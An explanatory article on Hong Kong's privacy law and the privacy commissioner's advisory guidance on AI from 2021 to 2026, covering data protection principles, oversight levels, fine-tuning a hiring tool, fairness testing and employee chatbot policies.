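# The Hong Kong privacy commissioner's guidance on AI, 2021 to 2026

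## Hong Kong's privacy law and the 2021 guidance on AI ethics

Hong Kong has no general law on artificial intelligence. The *Personal Data (Privacy) Ordinance* (Cap. 486, PDPO), a privacy statute from the 1990s, covers organisations that build or use AI with personal data. The Privacy Commissioner for Personal Data (PCPD) supervises compliance with the ordinance and has published a series of advisory documents on AI. The first, in August 2021, dealt with ethics. A framework for organisations that buy AI followed in 2024, then a checklist on employees' use of generative AI in 2025 and guidance on AI agents in August 2026.

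These documents restate legal duties and also recommend good practice that the law does not require, often on the same page. Readers who confuse the two will either overestimate what the commissioner can enforce or treat binding rules as optional.

### The Ordinance and those it binds

The Ordinance is technology-neutral, so the same rules apply to paper files and neural networks. Most of it came into force in December 1996, according to *Data Protected Hong Kong*, a summary by the law firm Linklaters last updated in June 2026. Large amendments in 2012 and 2021 dealt with direct marketing and doxxing (publishing someone's personal details to harm them). The Ordinance binds government departments as well as companies. The Chief Executive, who heads the Hong Kong government, appoints the commissioner for a five-year term, renewable once, but the commissioner is not legally a servant or agent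 of the government.

Personal data is data that relates to a living individual, makes it practicable to identify them, and is in a form that is practicable to access or process. It can include an opinion about a person. The law has no separate category of "sensitive" data, so the same basic rules apply to a face scan and a delivery address.

The duties fall on the *data user*, which is whoever controls the collection, holding, processing or use of the data, alone or with others. A *data processor* handles data on someone else's behalf and for no purpose of its own. If a bank pays for an AI service to transcribe customer calls, the bank is the data user and the supplier is its data processor. If the supplier also trains its own product on the recordings, it is using them for its own purpose and no longer fits the definition of a processor. It then becomes a data user too, to the extent that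 it controls that use.

### The six data protection principles

Those duties mostly come from six data protection principles (DPPs) in Schedule 1 to the Ordinance.

Under DPP 1, a data user may collect personal data only for a lawful purpose directly related to its functions or activities, only by lawful and fair means, and only in an amount that is adequate but not excessive. On or before collection, it must take all practicable steps to tell people what the data is for and which classes of persons may receive it. Organisations usually do this in a notice called a Personal Information Collection Statement. An employer that screens job applicants with AI can reasonably ask for their work history, but asking for ten years of social media posts in case the model finds a pattern in them would probably be excessive.

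DPP 2 covers accuracy and retention. Suppose a bank's credit-scoring model uses a record of an unpaid debt, and the bank has good grounds to believe that the customer has since repaid it. The bank must take all practicable steps to stop using the record for credit scoring until someone corrects it, or erase it. The bank also may not keep data for longer than the purpose requires, and this limit applies to old training sets.

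DPP 3 probably causes the most trouble for machine learning. A data user may not use personal data for a new purpose without the person's "prescribed consent", which means express consent, freely given and not since withdrawn in writing. A purpose is new if it is neither the original purpose of collection nor directly related to it. A shop that collects names and addresses for delivery, and later trains a model on them to predict each customer's spending, is very likely using them for a new purpose. Statistics and research are exempt, but only if the data is used for no other purpose and the published results identify nobody. A company that trains a model to use on its customers would struggle to meet the first condition.

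The commissioner applies this principle to ordinary conduct. *Privacy Commissioner’s Office (1) Follows up on Three Cases Involving Misuse* (2026), a PCPD press release that also announced the guidance on AI agents, describes three domestic helpers who gave their employers' names, addresses and telephone numbers to lenders when applying for loans. All three had breached DPP 3 and received warning letters.

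Under DPP 4, a data user must take all practicable steps to protect the data it holds against unauthorised or accidental access, processing, erasure, loss or use. The steps required depend partly on the kind of data and the harm that a leak could do. A clinic that keeps a chatbot's conversations with patients therefore has to protect them more closely than a restaurant protects its bookings.

DPP 5 requires data users to be open about their policies and practices, the kinds of personal data they hold and the main purposes they use it for. An insurer that runs past claims through a fraud-detection model should tell customers in a public policy that it holds claims records and uses them to detect fraud. DPP 5 does not expressly require the insurer to disclose that it uses AI to do this.

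DPP 6 gives people the right to ask to see their data and to have it corrected. If a letting agency's software turns down an applicant, he can request a copy of the data the agency holds about him, and the agency normally has 40 days to respond. If the copy lists the wrong employer, he can ask for a correction. He has no similar right to learn how the software weighed his employment against other factors.

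### What the law can compel

Breaching one of these principles is not in itself a crime. Section 64A of the Ordinance makes it an offence to contravene a requirement without reasonable excuse, but excludes the data protection principles. According to the PCPD's book on the principles, a data user generally becomes liable to punishment only after failing to comply with an enforcement notice.

Such a notice follows an investigation, which the commissioner must normally open on receiving a complaint and may open without one. If she finds that the data user is breaching or has breached the Ordinance, she may serve a written notice that identifies the requirement and the act that breached it, lists the steps to take and sets a deadline. She must consider whether the breach has caused or is likely to cause damage or distress. The data user has 14 days to appeal to the Administrative Appeals Board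 and ordinarily need not take the steps while the appeal is pending. In urgent cases, the commissioner can require action after seven days.

Ignoring the notice is a criminal offence. On a first conviction, the maximum penalty is two years in prison and a "level 5" fine, which CLIC's *Complaints penalties legal assistance*, a guide for the public, puts at HK$50,000. A later conviction doubles the maximum fine to HK$100,000. Daily penalties of HK$1,000 or HK$2,000 apply if the offence continues. A data user that complies and then deliberately repeats the same breach also commits an offence. These sums are small for a bank, and they apply only after a conviction in court. The commissioner cannot fine anyone for breaching a principle.

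Some duties are enforced more strictly because they are outside Schedule 1. Section 26 requires a data user to take all practicable steps to erase data that it no longer needs, unless another law forbids erasure or the public interest is against it. This largely repeats DPP 2, but the exception for breaches of the principles does not cover section 26. A company that keeps training data it no longer needs, without reasonable excuse, therefore risks a fine of up to HK$10,000 even if it has received no enforcement notice. Using personal data in direct marketing without consent is punishable by a fine of up to HK$500,000 and up to three years in prison, whether a person or a model chose the customers. Individuals can also sue for compensation, including for injured feelings, though a data user has a defence if it took reasonable care.

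The Ordinance does not regulate data processors directly, according to Linklaters. The data user must use "contractual or other means" to stop its processor from keeping data too long or letting it leak, and is responsible for what the processor does on its authority. When an organisation sends customer records to an AI supplier, the contract therefore sets duties that a statute would impose elsewhere.

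The Ordinance gives people no general right to refuse an automated decision or to have a human review it. The closest provision is section 30, which regulates "matching procedures". A matching procedure compares, other than by hand, data collected about ten or more people for one purpose with data collected about them for another, where the result may be used against any of them. For example, a public body that uses software to check welfare claimants against travel records needs the consent of every claimant or of the commissioner, unless a notice in the official Gazette or another listed law permits the procedure. Before it cuts anyone's payments, it must give written reasons and allow seven days for a reply, except where doing so would prejudice a criminal investigation. These safeguards apply only when datasets are compared, so they do not cover an automated system that rejects a loan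 using only the applicant's own form.

Sending prompts to a model hosted abroad can transfer personal data across borders. Section 33 would restrict such transfers, but it has never come into force, and in June 2026 Linklaters found no timetable for it. Other duties still apply to data sent abroad. The collection notice must cover the classes of recipients, DPP 3 limits what the data can be used for, and the duty to control processors applies "whether within or outside Hong Kong". The Ordinance also has no duty to report a data breach, but Kong's *Hong Kong plans to revive privacy law requiring firms to report* describes the commissioner's plan to consult lawmakers on one.

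### The standing of the guidance

The commissioner's AI documents are advisory. PCPD's *Guidance on the Ethical Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (the 2021 Guidance) carries a disclaimer that its suggestions are "for general reference only" and are not legal advice. An organisation can ignore all of them without breaking the law if it complies with the Ordinance. Adopting them does not exempt it from the Ordinance, so using customer data for a new purpose without consent would still breach DPP 3.

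Section 12 of the Ordinance lets the commissioner approve a code of practice, which has more legal force than guidance, after consulting those it will affect and publishing a notice in the Gazette. Breaking a code is not an offence either, but it shifts the burden in legal proceedings. Once somebody proves that a data user departed from a relevant provision, the court takes the point as established unless there is evidence that the data user complied in some other way. The 2021 Guidance is not such a code, and perhaps could not have been one in full, because a code gives practical guidance on the Ordinance's own requirements and much of the Guidance concerns ethics. It might still influence a judgment about whether an organisation took "all practicable steps", but the Ordinance gives it no special weight.

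### The 2021 Guidance

The commissioner published the Guidance on 18 August 2021. Its three basic values come from the Ethical Accountability Framework, which the office had issued in October 2018. The Guidance also draws on the work of the Global Privacy Assembly, a forum of more than 130 data protection regulators. The Assembly adopted a declaration on AI ethics in 2018 and a resolution in 2020 that set out 12 accountability measures for organisations. The Hong Kong office had co-chaired the Assembly's working group on AI since 2019.

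The European Commission had proposed its AI law four months before the guidance appeared, but the PCPD favoured guidance over legislation, noting that there was still no consensus on whether to regulate AI by statute or how far to go. It pointed to calls in Britain to scrap the existing right to opt out of fully automated decisions, for the sake of innovation. The office believed that guidance in Hong Kong "would facilitate innovation and the wider use of AI". The commissioner, Ada Chung Lai-ling, again cited the lack of consensus as background in webinar slides that September (Chung (2021), in *Guidance on the Ethical Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*). The office also had an economic motive. In the statement that launched the document, PCPD (2021) tied healthy AI development to Hong Kong's ambition to become a regional data hub. The uncertainty was real in 2021, but it is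 a reason to delay legislation, and that reason weakens as other places pass laws. In any case, the commissioner cannot enact a statute, and her role is to examine bills that others propose.

The scope is broad. The Guidance covers AI systems that use personal data and also those that identify, assess or monitor individuals, whether a company, a government department or a public body runs them. The commissioner asks organisations to start from three "Data Stewardship Values" and derives seven ethical principles from them:

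| Value | Principle | What the organisation should do |
|---|---|---|
| Being respectful | Accountability | Take responsibility for its actions and be able to justify them |
| | Human oversight | Match human involvement to the risk |
| | Transparency and interpretability | Disclose its use of AI and work to make decisions easier to interpret |
| | Data privacy | Handle personal data in line with the Ordinance |
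| Being beneficial | Beneficial AI | Provide benefits and minimise harm |
| | Reliability, robustness and security | Keep systems working as intended, resist attacks and have a fallback |
| Being fair | Fairness | Avoid unjust bias and unlawful discrimination |

The data privacy principle is the only one that simply refers back to the Ordinance. The security principle overlaps with DPP 4, and the transparency principle with DPPs 1 and 5. Most of the rest is ethical guidance that the Ordinance gives the commissioner no power to enforce.

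The PCPD organises its practical advice on applying the principles around four business processes. In the first, strategy and governance, senior management writes an AI strategy and sets up a committee to oversee each system from development to retirement. A top executive should lead the committee, with members from departments such as engineering, law, human resources and customer service. The strategy can include a "traffic light" system. Red uses are too risky to allow, green uses are low-risk and can go ahead without a stringent assessment, and all others are amber and need such an assessment before anyone decides. Each organisation chooses which uses fall into each category, so how strict the system is depends on the people running it.

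The second process is risk assessment and human oversight, for which the commissioner introduced three levels of human involvement that also appear in the 2024 framework. The third covers building and running the system. Developers should compare the model's decisions with those of people or older software, test it on unusual cases and unseen data, keep automatic logs, and be able to suspend the system promptly. Once the system is in use, they should review and retrain it, and reassess the risks whenever its function or surroundings change significantly.

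The fourth is communication, where the advice goes furthest beyond the law. Organisations should disclose that they are using AI unless this is obvious. If a system may significantly affect people, they should offer ways to correct errors, seek an explanation, ask for human intervention or opt out. These options are close to the rights that the Ordinance leaves out, but the commissioner qualifies them with "where possible", and people cannot enforce them if an organisation refuses. A good explanation would cover how far AI was involved, which types of data it used and why, and the main factors behind the outcome. The commissioner also accepts some secrecy. A company need not reveal which signs of fraud its software looks for, since customers could then evade detection.

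### Advice on preparing training data

Chung listed data minimisation, limits on use, accuracy and transparency among the principles that AI puts under strain. Machine learning tends to improve with more data, often reused from other sources, while DPP 1 limits how much data can be collected and DPP 3 limits its reuse.

The commissioner's advice to those who train models begins with their existing obligations. They must collect no more personal data than they need, by lawful and fair means. They must not use it for a purpose incompatible with the original one unless they have consent or have anonymised it. They must take practicable steps to keep it accurate and secure, and must erase or anonymise it once it has served its purpose. The commissioner uses "must" for these obligations and cites the relevant principle for each, then switches to "should" and recommends techniques for use "where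 appropriate".

The simplest way to use less personal data is to discard personal characteristics that are irrelevant to the task. An organisation can then replace the remaining raw data with one of three substitutes. *Anonymised* data cannot be used to identify an individual, so it is not personal data and the Ordinance does not apply to it. *Pseudonymised* data has codes in place of names and other identifiers. Somebody with the key, or enough additional information, can still identify the people in it, so it remains personal data and all six principles still apply. For example, a hospital that swaps patients' names for numbers but keeps the list has only pseudonymised its records. *Synthetic* data is generated artificially and does not relate to real people. The commissioner says it "should have no privacy risks", which is optimistic, because a generator fitted to real records can sometimes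 reproduce parts of them.

Differential privacy is a property of the way in which someone releases data, usually achieved by adding small random changes. The commissioner describes it informally: an observer should be left uncertain whether any particular person's data is in the set. The standard mathematical definition makes this exact. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one person's record, and a randomised procedure M for releasing results. M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs,

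P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S).

When ε is close to zero, the output is almost equally likely with or without any one person's data, so it reveals very little about them. A larger ε allows more accurate results but gives weaker protection. The Guidance doesn't specify a value for ε, so a developer could follow this advice and still give people almost no protection.

Federated learning trains a shared model without moving the underlying data. For example, several hospitals can each train a model on their own patients' records and send only the trained models to a central server, which combines them. There is less to steal because no central database of patients is created.

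The rest of the advice concerns data quality. Developers should know where their data came from, check it for anomalies, test it for fairness before training, and keep records of its sources, permitted uses and storage. If some groups are under-represented, the commissioner suggests rebalancing the data. For example, in a recruitment dataset with 900 records of men and 100 of women, *random over-sampling* would duplicate women's records until the numbers were closer, and *random under-sampling* would delete some of the men's. Over-sampling adds no new information about women, and under-sampling discards information about men, but either can stop a model from treating the majority as the norm.

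The commissioner's own examples show the limits of rebalancing. Chung described an algorithm that American hospitals used to pick patients for extra care. Only 17.7% of the patients it picked were dark-skinned. The algorithm used medical spending to measure need, and because poorer dark-skinned patients spent less on healthcare, it wrongly classed them as needing less. Duplicating their records would have reinforced this error, and fixing it required a better measure of need. Testing for bias is also in some tension with data minimisation, because a developer who has deleted all records of sex or ethnicity as irrelevant will find it hard to check whether a model treats the groups alike. The sensible reading of the Guidance is that testing for bias makes such data relevant, but the Guidance does not say so explicitly.

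An appendix turns the whole document into a self-assessment checklist of 33 yes-or-no questions, with a column for further action. There is no pass mark, and organisations don't have to file their answers. One question covers both minimising the use of personal data and complying with the Ordinance, with synthetic data as an example of how to do so. This is a weakness, because a "no" might mean that the organisation is breaking the law or only that it hasn't used a particular technique.

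Nearly all of this advice is for organisations that develop their own AI, and only one page is for buyers. The PCPD suggests that buyers test off-the-shelf systems before use and ask contractors to follow the Guidance. It warns that buyers remain accountable for decisions made by systems others built.

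## The 2024 Model Framework for organisations that buy AI

Buying AI became more common soon after 2021, largely because of foundation models, which are trained on vast amounts of data and can be adapted by others to many tasks. The language models behind chatbots are an example. Building a foundation model is slow and expensive, so many organisations, especially smaller ones, buy a finished product or pay a supplier to adapt an existing model. The commissioner addressed these organisations in June 2024 in PCPD's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), subtitled *Model Personal Data Protection Framework* (the Model Framework). She observed that buying AI splits responsibility for its ethical use. The supplier knows how the model was trained, and the customer decides whom to use it on.

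The Model Framework is for organisations that buy AI from others and handle personal data when they customise or run it. It covers generative AI as well as systems that predict or classify. The privacy commissioner's office still refers organisations that build their own models to the 2021 Guidance. Like that guidance, the Model Framework is advisory, and it keeps the same values and principles. Stephenson Harwood's *Hong Kong Privacy Commissioner's new Model AI Framework* (2024) describes it as "non-binding". The office consulted AI suppliers, among others, on the draft, according to its launch statement, PCPD's *Privacy Commissioner’s Office Publishes “Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

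In her preface, Chung calls the Model Framework "the first of its kind in the Asia-Pacific region". Baker McKenzie's *New personal data privacy framework for the adoption of artificial intelligence* (2024) reports only that it is "said to be" the first. Mayer Brown's *Hong Kong PCPD Issues Model Personal Data Protection AI Framework* (2024) points out that several Asian regulators had already issued guidance on AI. The Model Framework's own reference list includes Singapore's 2024 guidelines on personal data in AI recommendation and decision systems. Chung's claim is probably true only if "kind" is read narrowly, for example as a full privacy framework for organisations that buy AI.

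### Duties and good practice

The four parts follow the four business processes of 2021, with customisation in place of development. Each mixes law with advice:

| Part | Duties under the Ordinance | Good practice |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy and governance | Use contracts or other means to control processors' retention and security (DPPs 2 and 4) | AI strategy, inventory, committee, supplier checks, training |
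| Risk assessment and oversight | No separate duty to assess risk, but DPPs 1 to 4 apply to the data | Risk assessment, human oversight, a record of trade-offs |
| Customisation and management | Collect no excessive data (DPP 1); keep it accurate and erase it when no longer needed (DPP 2, section 26); get consent for new purposes (DPP 3); keep it secure (DPP 4) | Testing, red teaming, logs, monitoring, incident plan, audits |
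| Communication | State purposes and recipients (DPP 1); publish data policies (DPP 5); answer access and correction requests (DPP 6) | Disclosure of AI use, explanations, human intervention, opt-out |

The wording does not reliably distinguish legal duties from recommendations. The commissioner mostly keeps "must" for legal duties, but she also writes that organisations "should" ensure compliance with the Ordinance, even though compliance is mandatory. The recommendations in the right-hand column can also matter in law. A company that skipped an obvious security test might struggle to show that it had taken "all practicable steps" under DPP 4.

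One example can illustrate all four parts. A company buys a tool that ranks job applicants and fine-tunes it (trains it further) on its own past hiring records.

### Strategy, suppliers and roles

The 2024 Model Framework recommends that an organisation's senior managers start by writing an AI strategy, which should now include an inventory of AI systems. The framework drops the earlier traffic-light scheme and keeps only the list of uses too risky to allow, which organisations should revise as the technology changes. It also adds procurement staff and internal auditors to the AI governance committee, which should report to the board.

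Under the Model Framework, the company should decide before buying what the tool is for and which privacy, security and ethical requirements to give suppliers. It should check suppliers' competence and decide which international standards they should meet, such as ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI. It also needs criteria, perhaps a scoring system, for sending a purchase to the committee, and a policy on handling the tool's output.

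The company then has to work out who is responsible for the data. It is a data user, because it decides which records to use for fine-tuning and whose applications to rank. The supplier is likely to be a data processor if it only provides a platform and does not decide the input data or the output. That example doesn't quite fit a ranking tool, because a supplier that built the model has already influenced its output. The Ordinance has a more useful test here, which is whether the supplier uses the data for its own purposes.

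A supplier that kept the hiring records to improve its own product would fail that test. The company would probably also need the applicants' consent under DPP 3 to give the supplier records for that purpose, because the Ordinance's definition of "use" includes disclosing or transferring data. The simplest solution is a contract that forbids such reuse, alongside the retention and security terms the law already calls for. If the tool runs on a cloud service abroad, the company should also check whether the law there restricts sending the data back.

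### Risk factors and the three levels of oversight

A team from several departments, including privacy staff, should assess the risks during procurement and again after any significant update. PCPD lists six privacy factors:

- the permitted uses of the data
- its volume, including how much the supplier needed to train the product
- its sensitivity
- its quality
- its security
- the probability and severity of privacy harms

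The team should then consider the wider benefits and harms, whether the safeguards are adequate, and how likely, severe and lasting the effects on people would be. The risk depends on how the product is used as much as on the product itself. For example, a generative tool that translates internal documents is less likely to affect people significantly than one that answers customers directly.

The test for accepting residual risks has become stricter. In 2021, the PCPD accepted residual risks that were "as low as reasonably practicable and proportionate to the benefits". The 2024 test still requires organisations to minimise risks as far as reasonably practicable, but the potential benefits to stakeholders must now "significantly outweigh" the remaining risks. The commissioner doesn't say that the benefits have to reach the people who bear the risks, so a company might count its savings from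 faster hiring against the harm to applicants whom its AI tool wrongly ranks low.

The level of risk determines how closely people should supervise the system:

- **Human-in-the-loop:** people keep control of the decision-making process. High-risk systems should work this way.
- **Human-in-command:** people use the output, oversee the system's operation and intervene when necessary. This is for cases where neither of the other levels is suitable.
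- **Human-out-of-the-loop:** the system decides without human intervention. This is acceptable where risks are minimal or low.

The commissioner gives five examples of uses that may carry higher risk. Four were also on the 2021 list: identifying people in real time from biometric data, deciding eligibility for welfare or public services, assessing job applicants or employees, and judging creditworthiness for automated financial decisions. The fifth, AI-assisted analysis of medical images or AI-assisted therapies, is new. The 2024 list also broadens the older entries by dropping two limits. In 2021, the biometric example referred to identification that might lead to adverse action against someone, and the welfare example covered only public authorities.

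The ranking tool is on this list, so the company should keep a human in the loop. Organisations may consider human-in-command if closer control is "not cost-effective or practicable", and a company with thousands of applicants could try to rely on this. But the commissioner says without qualification that a high-risk system should have a human in the loop, so the better reading is that cost can justify human-in-command only for systems with moderate risks.

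### Whether the reviewer is really in control

Suppose the company appoints a recruiter to review the rankings, and she accepts nearly all of them. There is formally a human in the loop, but she may be relying too much on the system's output, a tendency the commissioner calls "automation bias". The commissioner says that reviewers should remain aware of this tendency. They should also be able to interpret the output, have the authority to veto it, and get explanations from the supplier where appropriate, so that oversight is not "merely a gesture". The 2021 Guidance covered automation bias in similar terms, but it expected reviewers to "fully understand" what the system could and could not do. The 2024 Model Framework asks for understanding "to the extent possible", which is more realistic for a bought product but also less demanding.

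Awareness is a weak safeguard, and the Model Framework provides no way to measure whether it works. It doesn't set a minimum time per application or suggest an acceptance rate that should cause concern. A high acceptance rate proves little by itself, since a recruiter would also agree with a very good tool most of the time. The company needs to know whether she would notice a bad ranking. It could find out by having her judge a sample of applications before she sees the tool's ranking, or by inserting a few deliberate errors. The commissioner recommends comparing the system's decisions with human ones before deployment, and a company could continue to do so afterwards.

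The bigger problem may be the applications that the reviewer never opens. If 500 people apply and she reads only the top 20, she can reject a weak candidate on the shortlist, but she won't see a strong one ranked 300th. However carefully she reads those 20, the tool has in effect decided the other 480 applications alone. To have real control, she would need to read at least some of the low-ranked applications and be able to move them up.

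### Four trade-offs

The commissioner accepts that her recommendations can conflict, and describes four cases. In the first, accuracy conflicts with explainability. A decision tree is easy to follow but often predicts less accurately than a deep neural network, whose workings are hard to interpret. An organisation may prefer the more explainable model when a decision affects someone's access to services and a reviewer would have to explain it. The same reasoning would apply to decisions about jobs.

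In the second, data accuracy conflicts with data minimisation, since more personal data may make a model more accurate and fairer. In the third, explainability conflicts with security and privacy, because a detailed explanation can reveal personal data or show an attacker how the model works. The fourth concerns privacy-enhancing techniques such as synthetic data and differential privacy, which reduce the use of personal data but may make the output less accurate.

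Organisations should record how they resolved each conflict and why. Legal requirements apply however they resolve it, which limits the second trade-off. The company can argue that it needs more data to rank applicants fairly, but DPP 1 still prohibits it from collecting an excessive amount.

### Preparing the hiring records

Customisation in the Model Framework includes fine-tuning and *grounding*, which links a model to outside sources of information. A common form is retrieval, where the system looks up relevant documents each time someone asks a question. Any personal data loaded to answer a question should be discarded afterwards. Grounding the company's tool in job descriptions could be less intrusive than training it on thousands of old applications.

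If the company does fine-tune the tool, it needs to know which records it may lawfully keep and use. PCPD's *Code of Practice on Human Resource Management* (2016) has more specific rules and, as an approved code, carries legal weight that the AI guidance lacks. An employer should keep a rejected applicant's data for no more than two years after the rejection, unless the applicant expressly agrees to a longer period or a continuing reason obliges the employer to keep it. For employees, the limit is seven years after they leave. A training set going back five years could therefore include many people the company hired but almost nobody it rejected more than two years ago.

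Training a recruitment tool on old applications also raises a question of purpose. An employer may use an old application in a later recruitment exercise if it has a retention policy with a fixed period and the applicant has not objected. This rule seems intended for employers that want to reconsider the same person. Using the application to train a tool that ranks other people is arguably a new purpose, which would need consent under DPP 3. Neither document settles the point. Anonymising the records would avoid the problem, but a detailed career history can identify someone even without a name. Asking for consent is the cautious course. Some employers will have little data to train on anyway. PCPD praised one for not entering unsuccessful applicants' data into its human resources system.

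The company should then remove any data the tool does not need. The commissioner gives the example of a fashion retailer that fine-tunes a chatbot on purchases and browsing histories. The retailer does not need names or contact details for this. For hiring, the company would similarly keep experience, skills and qualifications and leave out names, addresses and identity card numbers. Hobbies are likely to be excessive unless they are relevant to the job. The data on rejected applicants should not include health data from a medical examination, because an employer may collect it only after making a conditional offer.

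Sex and ethnicity are harder because data minimisation is in tension with testing for bias. The PCPD now at least acknowledges that broader datasets may produce "more accurate and fairer output". It has also dropped its claim that synthetic data should carry no privacy risks.

### Testing and monitoring

Before using the tool, the company should test it on *holdout data*, records kept out of the fine-tuning. With 2,000 past applications, it might train on 1,600 and test on the other 400. If the tool does much better on the first group, it has *overfitted*, meaning it has learned the details of particular records rather than patterns that apply to new ones. Overfitting also makes it easier for an attacker to extract personal data from the model. A serious limit of the holdout test here is that it measures how well the tool reproduces past hiring decisions, so a tool that has copied the company's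 old prejudices could pass easily.

The commissioner recommends fairness tests but warns that some measures of fairness are incompatible. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. A tool that shortlists 60% of the qualified people in each group, and nobody else, picks 30 men and 18 women. This satisfies *equality of opportunity*, because qualified men and women have the same chance of being picked, but not *demographic parity*, which requires the tool to pick the same share of all men and all women. The commissioner lets organisations choose the measure that suits the context.

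Security tests include *red teaming*, in which testers attack the system as an adversary would, for example with malicious prompts. An applicant might hide such a prompt in a CV. Staff need rules on what they may enter into the system, and the system should keep logs so that somebody can trace an output later. Logs of job applications contain personal data too, so the company should record only what it needs and erase the logs when appropriate.

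The checks continue after launch because a model's performance can decline, which the commissioner calls *model drift*. The data may change, for instance if applicants start writing their CVs with chatbots, or the target may change if the company starts looking for different skills. Either change could require retraining the model. The company should also run regular internal audits to check that it follows its own policies, and report the results to the board.

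The commissioner also recommends an AI incident response plan with six steps:

1. **Define an incident.** One suggested definition covers events in which AI harms people, property or the environment, including by infringing privacy or other human rights.
2. **Monitor.** Watch for the harms that the risk assessment predicted, and have a procedure for others.
3. **Report.** Give staff, customers and business partners a way to raise problems.
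4. **Contain.** A designated person pauses or stops the system and disconnects it from others. The organisation tells the relevant regulators and the people affected as soon as practicable.
5. **Investigate.** Staff find the cause and fix it, and restart the system only after confirming that they have minimised the risk of further harm.
6. **Recover.** The organisation records what it learned and revises its policies, purchasing and training.

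If the company discovered that its tool was marking down everyone with a career break, it would stop the ranking, reassess the affected applications by hand and retrain or replace the model. Telling the commissioner would be good practice but not mandatory, since the Ordinance does not require organisations to report even a data breach.

### What applicants must be told

The company's collection notice should tell applicants the purposes and recipients of the data and whether they must provide it, unless that is obvious. The company must also explain their rights to access and correct the data, and whom to contact, no later than when it first uses the data. The commissioner gives "the AI supplier" as an example of a recipient, and AI training and automated decision-making as examples of purposes.

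It is less clear that the notice must mention AI. Under the recruitment code, an employer may state its purposes "in general or specific terms", and the code's sample refers only to assessing candidates' suitability. A company could argue that this wording covers ranking by software. The argument would be much weaker for fine-tuning, which does not assess the person whose data the company uses. A clear notice would state that software ranks applications, that a supplier processes them and, if true, that the company will use them to train the tool.

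Applicants can also ask for their data. Under the recruitment code, this includes data that the employer compiles during selection, which probably covers the tool's score. An employer may refuse a request made before the post is filled, but only if applicants can appeal against the hiring decision, and in most recruitment they can't.

The rest is good practice, and the advice on disclosing AI use, explaining decisions and offering human intervention largely carries over from 2021. The company should also consider publishing the results of its risk assessment if they contain no commercial secrets. An explanation can describe the main factors behind the system's decisions in general and behind one person's result. A rejected applicant would want to know what affected his own result, for example that the tool gave great weight to a licence he lacks. If the company can't explain the result, it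 should say so.

The 2024 Model Framework gives weaker advice on opting out than the 2021 guidance did. The 2021 guidance recommended that organisations offer an opt-out "where possible" for systems with a significant impact. The Model Framework recommends only that they "carefully consider" whether to offer one, so a company that does so and still requires every applicant to go through an AI tool has followed the recommendation.

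## Guidance on employees' use of generative AI and on AI agents, 2025 and 2026

Staff have often already chosen which AI tools to use at work, although the Model Framework assumes that their organisation chooses. A clinic receptionist answering a patient's long complaint can paste it into a free chatbot, and the clinic may never find out. The chatbot's provider then holds the patient's name and symptoms. PCPD's *Fostering AI Security* (2025) warns that chatbots may store users' prompts and files to train the underlying models, which makes them attractive to hackers. It cites a Korean technology company whose employees caused a leak by entering sensitive source code into a chatbot.

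If a clinic receptionist pastes a complaint into a chatbot, this could breach DPP 3 or DPP 4, and the clinic would be answerable as well as the receptionist. Section 65 of the Ordinance treats what employees do in the course of their work as the employer's act too, whether or not the employer knew of it. In proceedings over an employee's act, the employer has a defence if it took practicable steps to prevent the act, and a clear policy on chatbots is an obvious first step. The commissioner published a three-page checklist for employers writing such a policy on 31 March 2025.

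### The 2024 survey and its 28%

Little evidence exists on how much employees use AI in secret. In *Employers urged to draw line on AI use*, Cheng Wong reports Chung's view that many employees use generative AI without their employers' knowledge. PCPD (2025) cites a study by the Hong Kong Federation of Trade Unions in which nearly 70% of employees did not regularly or proactively tell their employers that they used generative AI. More than 40% had little concern about liability for exposing or mishandling data.

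The commissioner's own figures come from a survey she commissioned from the Hong Kong Productivity Council. According to PCPD (2024), the council interviewed 442 enterprises by telephone in September and October 2024, and 69% of them thought that using AI in their operations posed significant privacy risks. The 69% overstates their concern, because it
includes many who saw only "somewhat significant" risks. Chung's Chinese-language slides, 鍾's *生成式AI時代的私隱保障新篇章* (2025), divide it into 8% who saw very significant risks, 16% who saw significant ones and 45% who saw "somewhat significant" ones.

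The most quoted result is that only 28% had a policy on AI security risks, but accounts differ on which group this describes. Wynna Wong, in *Less than 30% of Hong Kong organisations have AI guidelines for staff*, applies it to all organisations. In a June 2025 column, Chung applied it to the enterprises that recognised significant risks. The full survey report, PCPD's *香港企業網絡保安準備指數及 AI 安全風險調查 2024* (2024), gives it as a share of enterprises that already used AI in their operations, which made up only 21% of the sample. On a simple count, that is about 26 of 93 enterprises. A policy on AI security risks may also not cover what staff can type into a chatbot.

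Managers or IT officers answered the survey questions, according to PCPD's *Cyber Security and AI Security* (2024), so they could report only the AI use they knew about. Three-quarters of the enterprises using AI said they would not provide data to third parties when using it. The true share was probably lower, because an employee who pastes a customer's email into a public chatbot is providing data to a third party, possibly without the respondent's knowledge.

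### What the employee checklist covers

The checklist has five headings, which PCPD's *Privacy Commissioner's Office Publishes (1) Checklist on Guidelines* (2025) sets out in detail.

First, an employer should set the scope of permitted use by naming the tools that staff may use, whether public or built in-house, and the tasks they may use them for, such as drafting, summarising or making images. It should also state whether the policy covers everyone or only certain departments or ranks.

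Under the second heading, protection of personal data, the policy should state what types and amounts of information staff may enter into generative AI tools, and whether this includes personal data. It should cover permitted uses of the output and its storage and deletion. Joanne Wong (2025), in *PCPD's Checklist on Guidelines for the Use of Generative AI by Employees*, adds that it should explain whether, when and how staff must anonymise personal data in the output before using it further. The policy should also be consistent with the employer's other rules on data and information security.

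The third is lawful and ethical use and prevention of bias. The policy should forbid unlawful or harmful uses and make employees responsible for proofreading and fact-checking the tool's output, and for correcting and reporting biased output. It should also explain when and how to label or watermark AI-generated material.

The fourth heading is data security. The employer decides who may use the tools and on which devices, for example only work laptops. It could limit access to people who need the tools for their work, have had training and have permission. Those people should use strong passwords with multi-factor authentication and keep the tool's security settings strict. They should report incidents, including any unauthorised entry of personal data into a chatbot, under the employer's AI incident response plan. The last heading is the consequences of breaking the policy, which the employer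 should spell out.

To support staff, the commissioner also suggests that employers remind them of the policy and tell them about changes, train them in what the tools can and cannot do, set up a support team, and collect feedback. Training should encourage employees to read a tool's privacy policy and terms of use. This is useful because those terms often determine whether the provider may train its models on what employees type.

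The checklist sets out which decisions employers should make but leaves the decisions to them. An employer could cover all five headings in its policy and still risk breaching the Ordinance, for example by letting staff paste customer files into any free chatbot. In her June 2025 column, Chung did argue against one option, a blanket ban on AI tools, which she called "obviously not the optimal solution". The union's figures give her some support, since a ban would do little about use that employers can't see.

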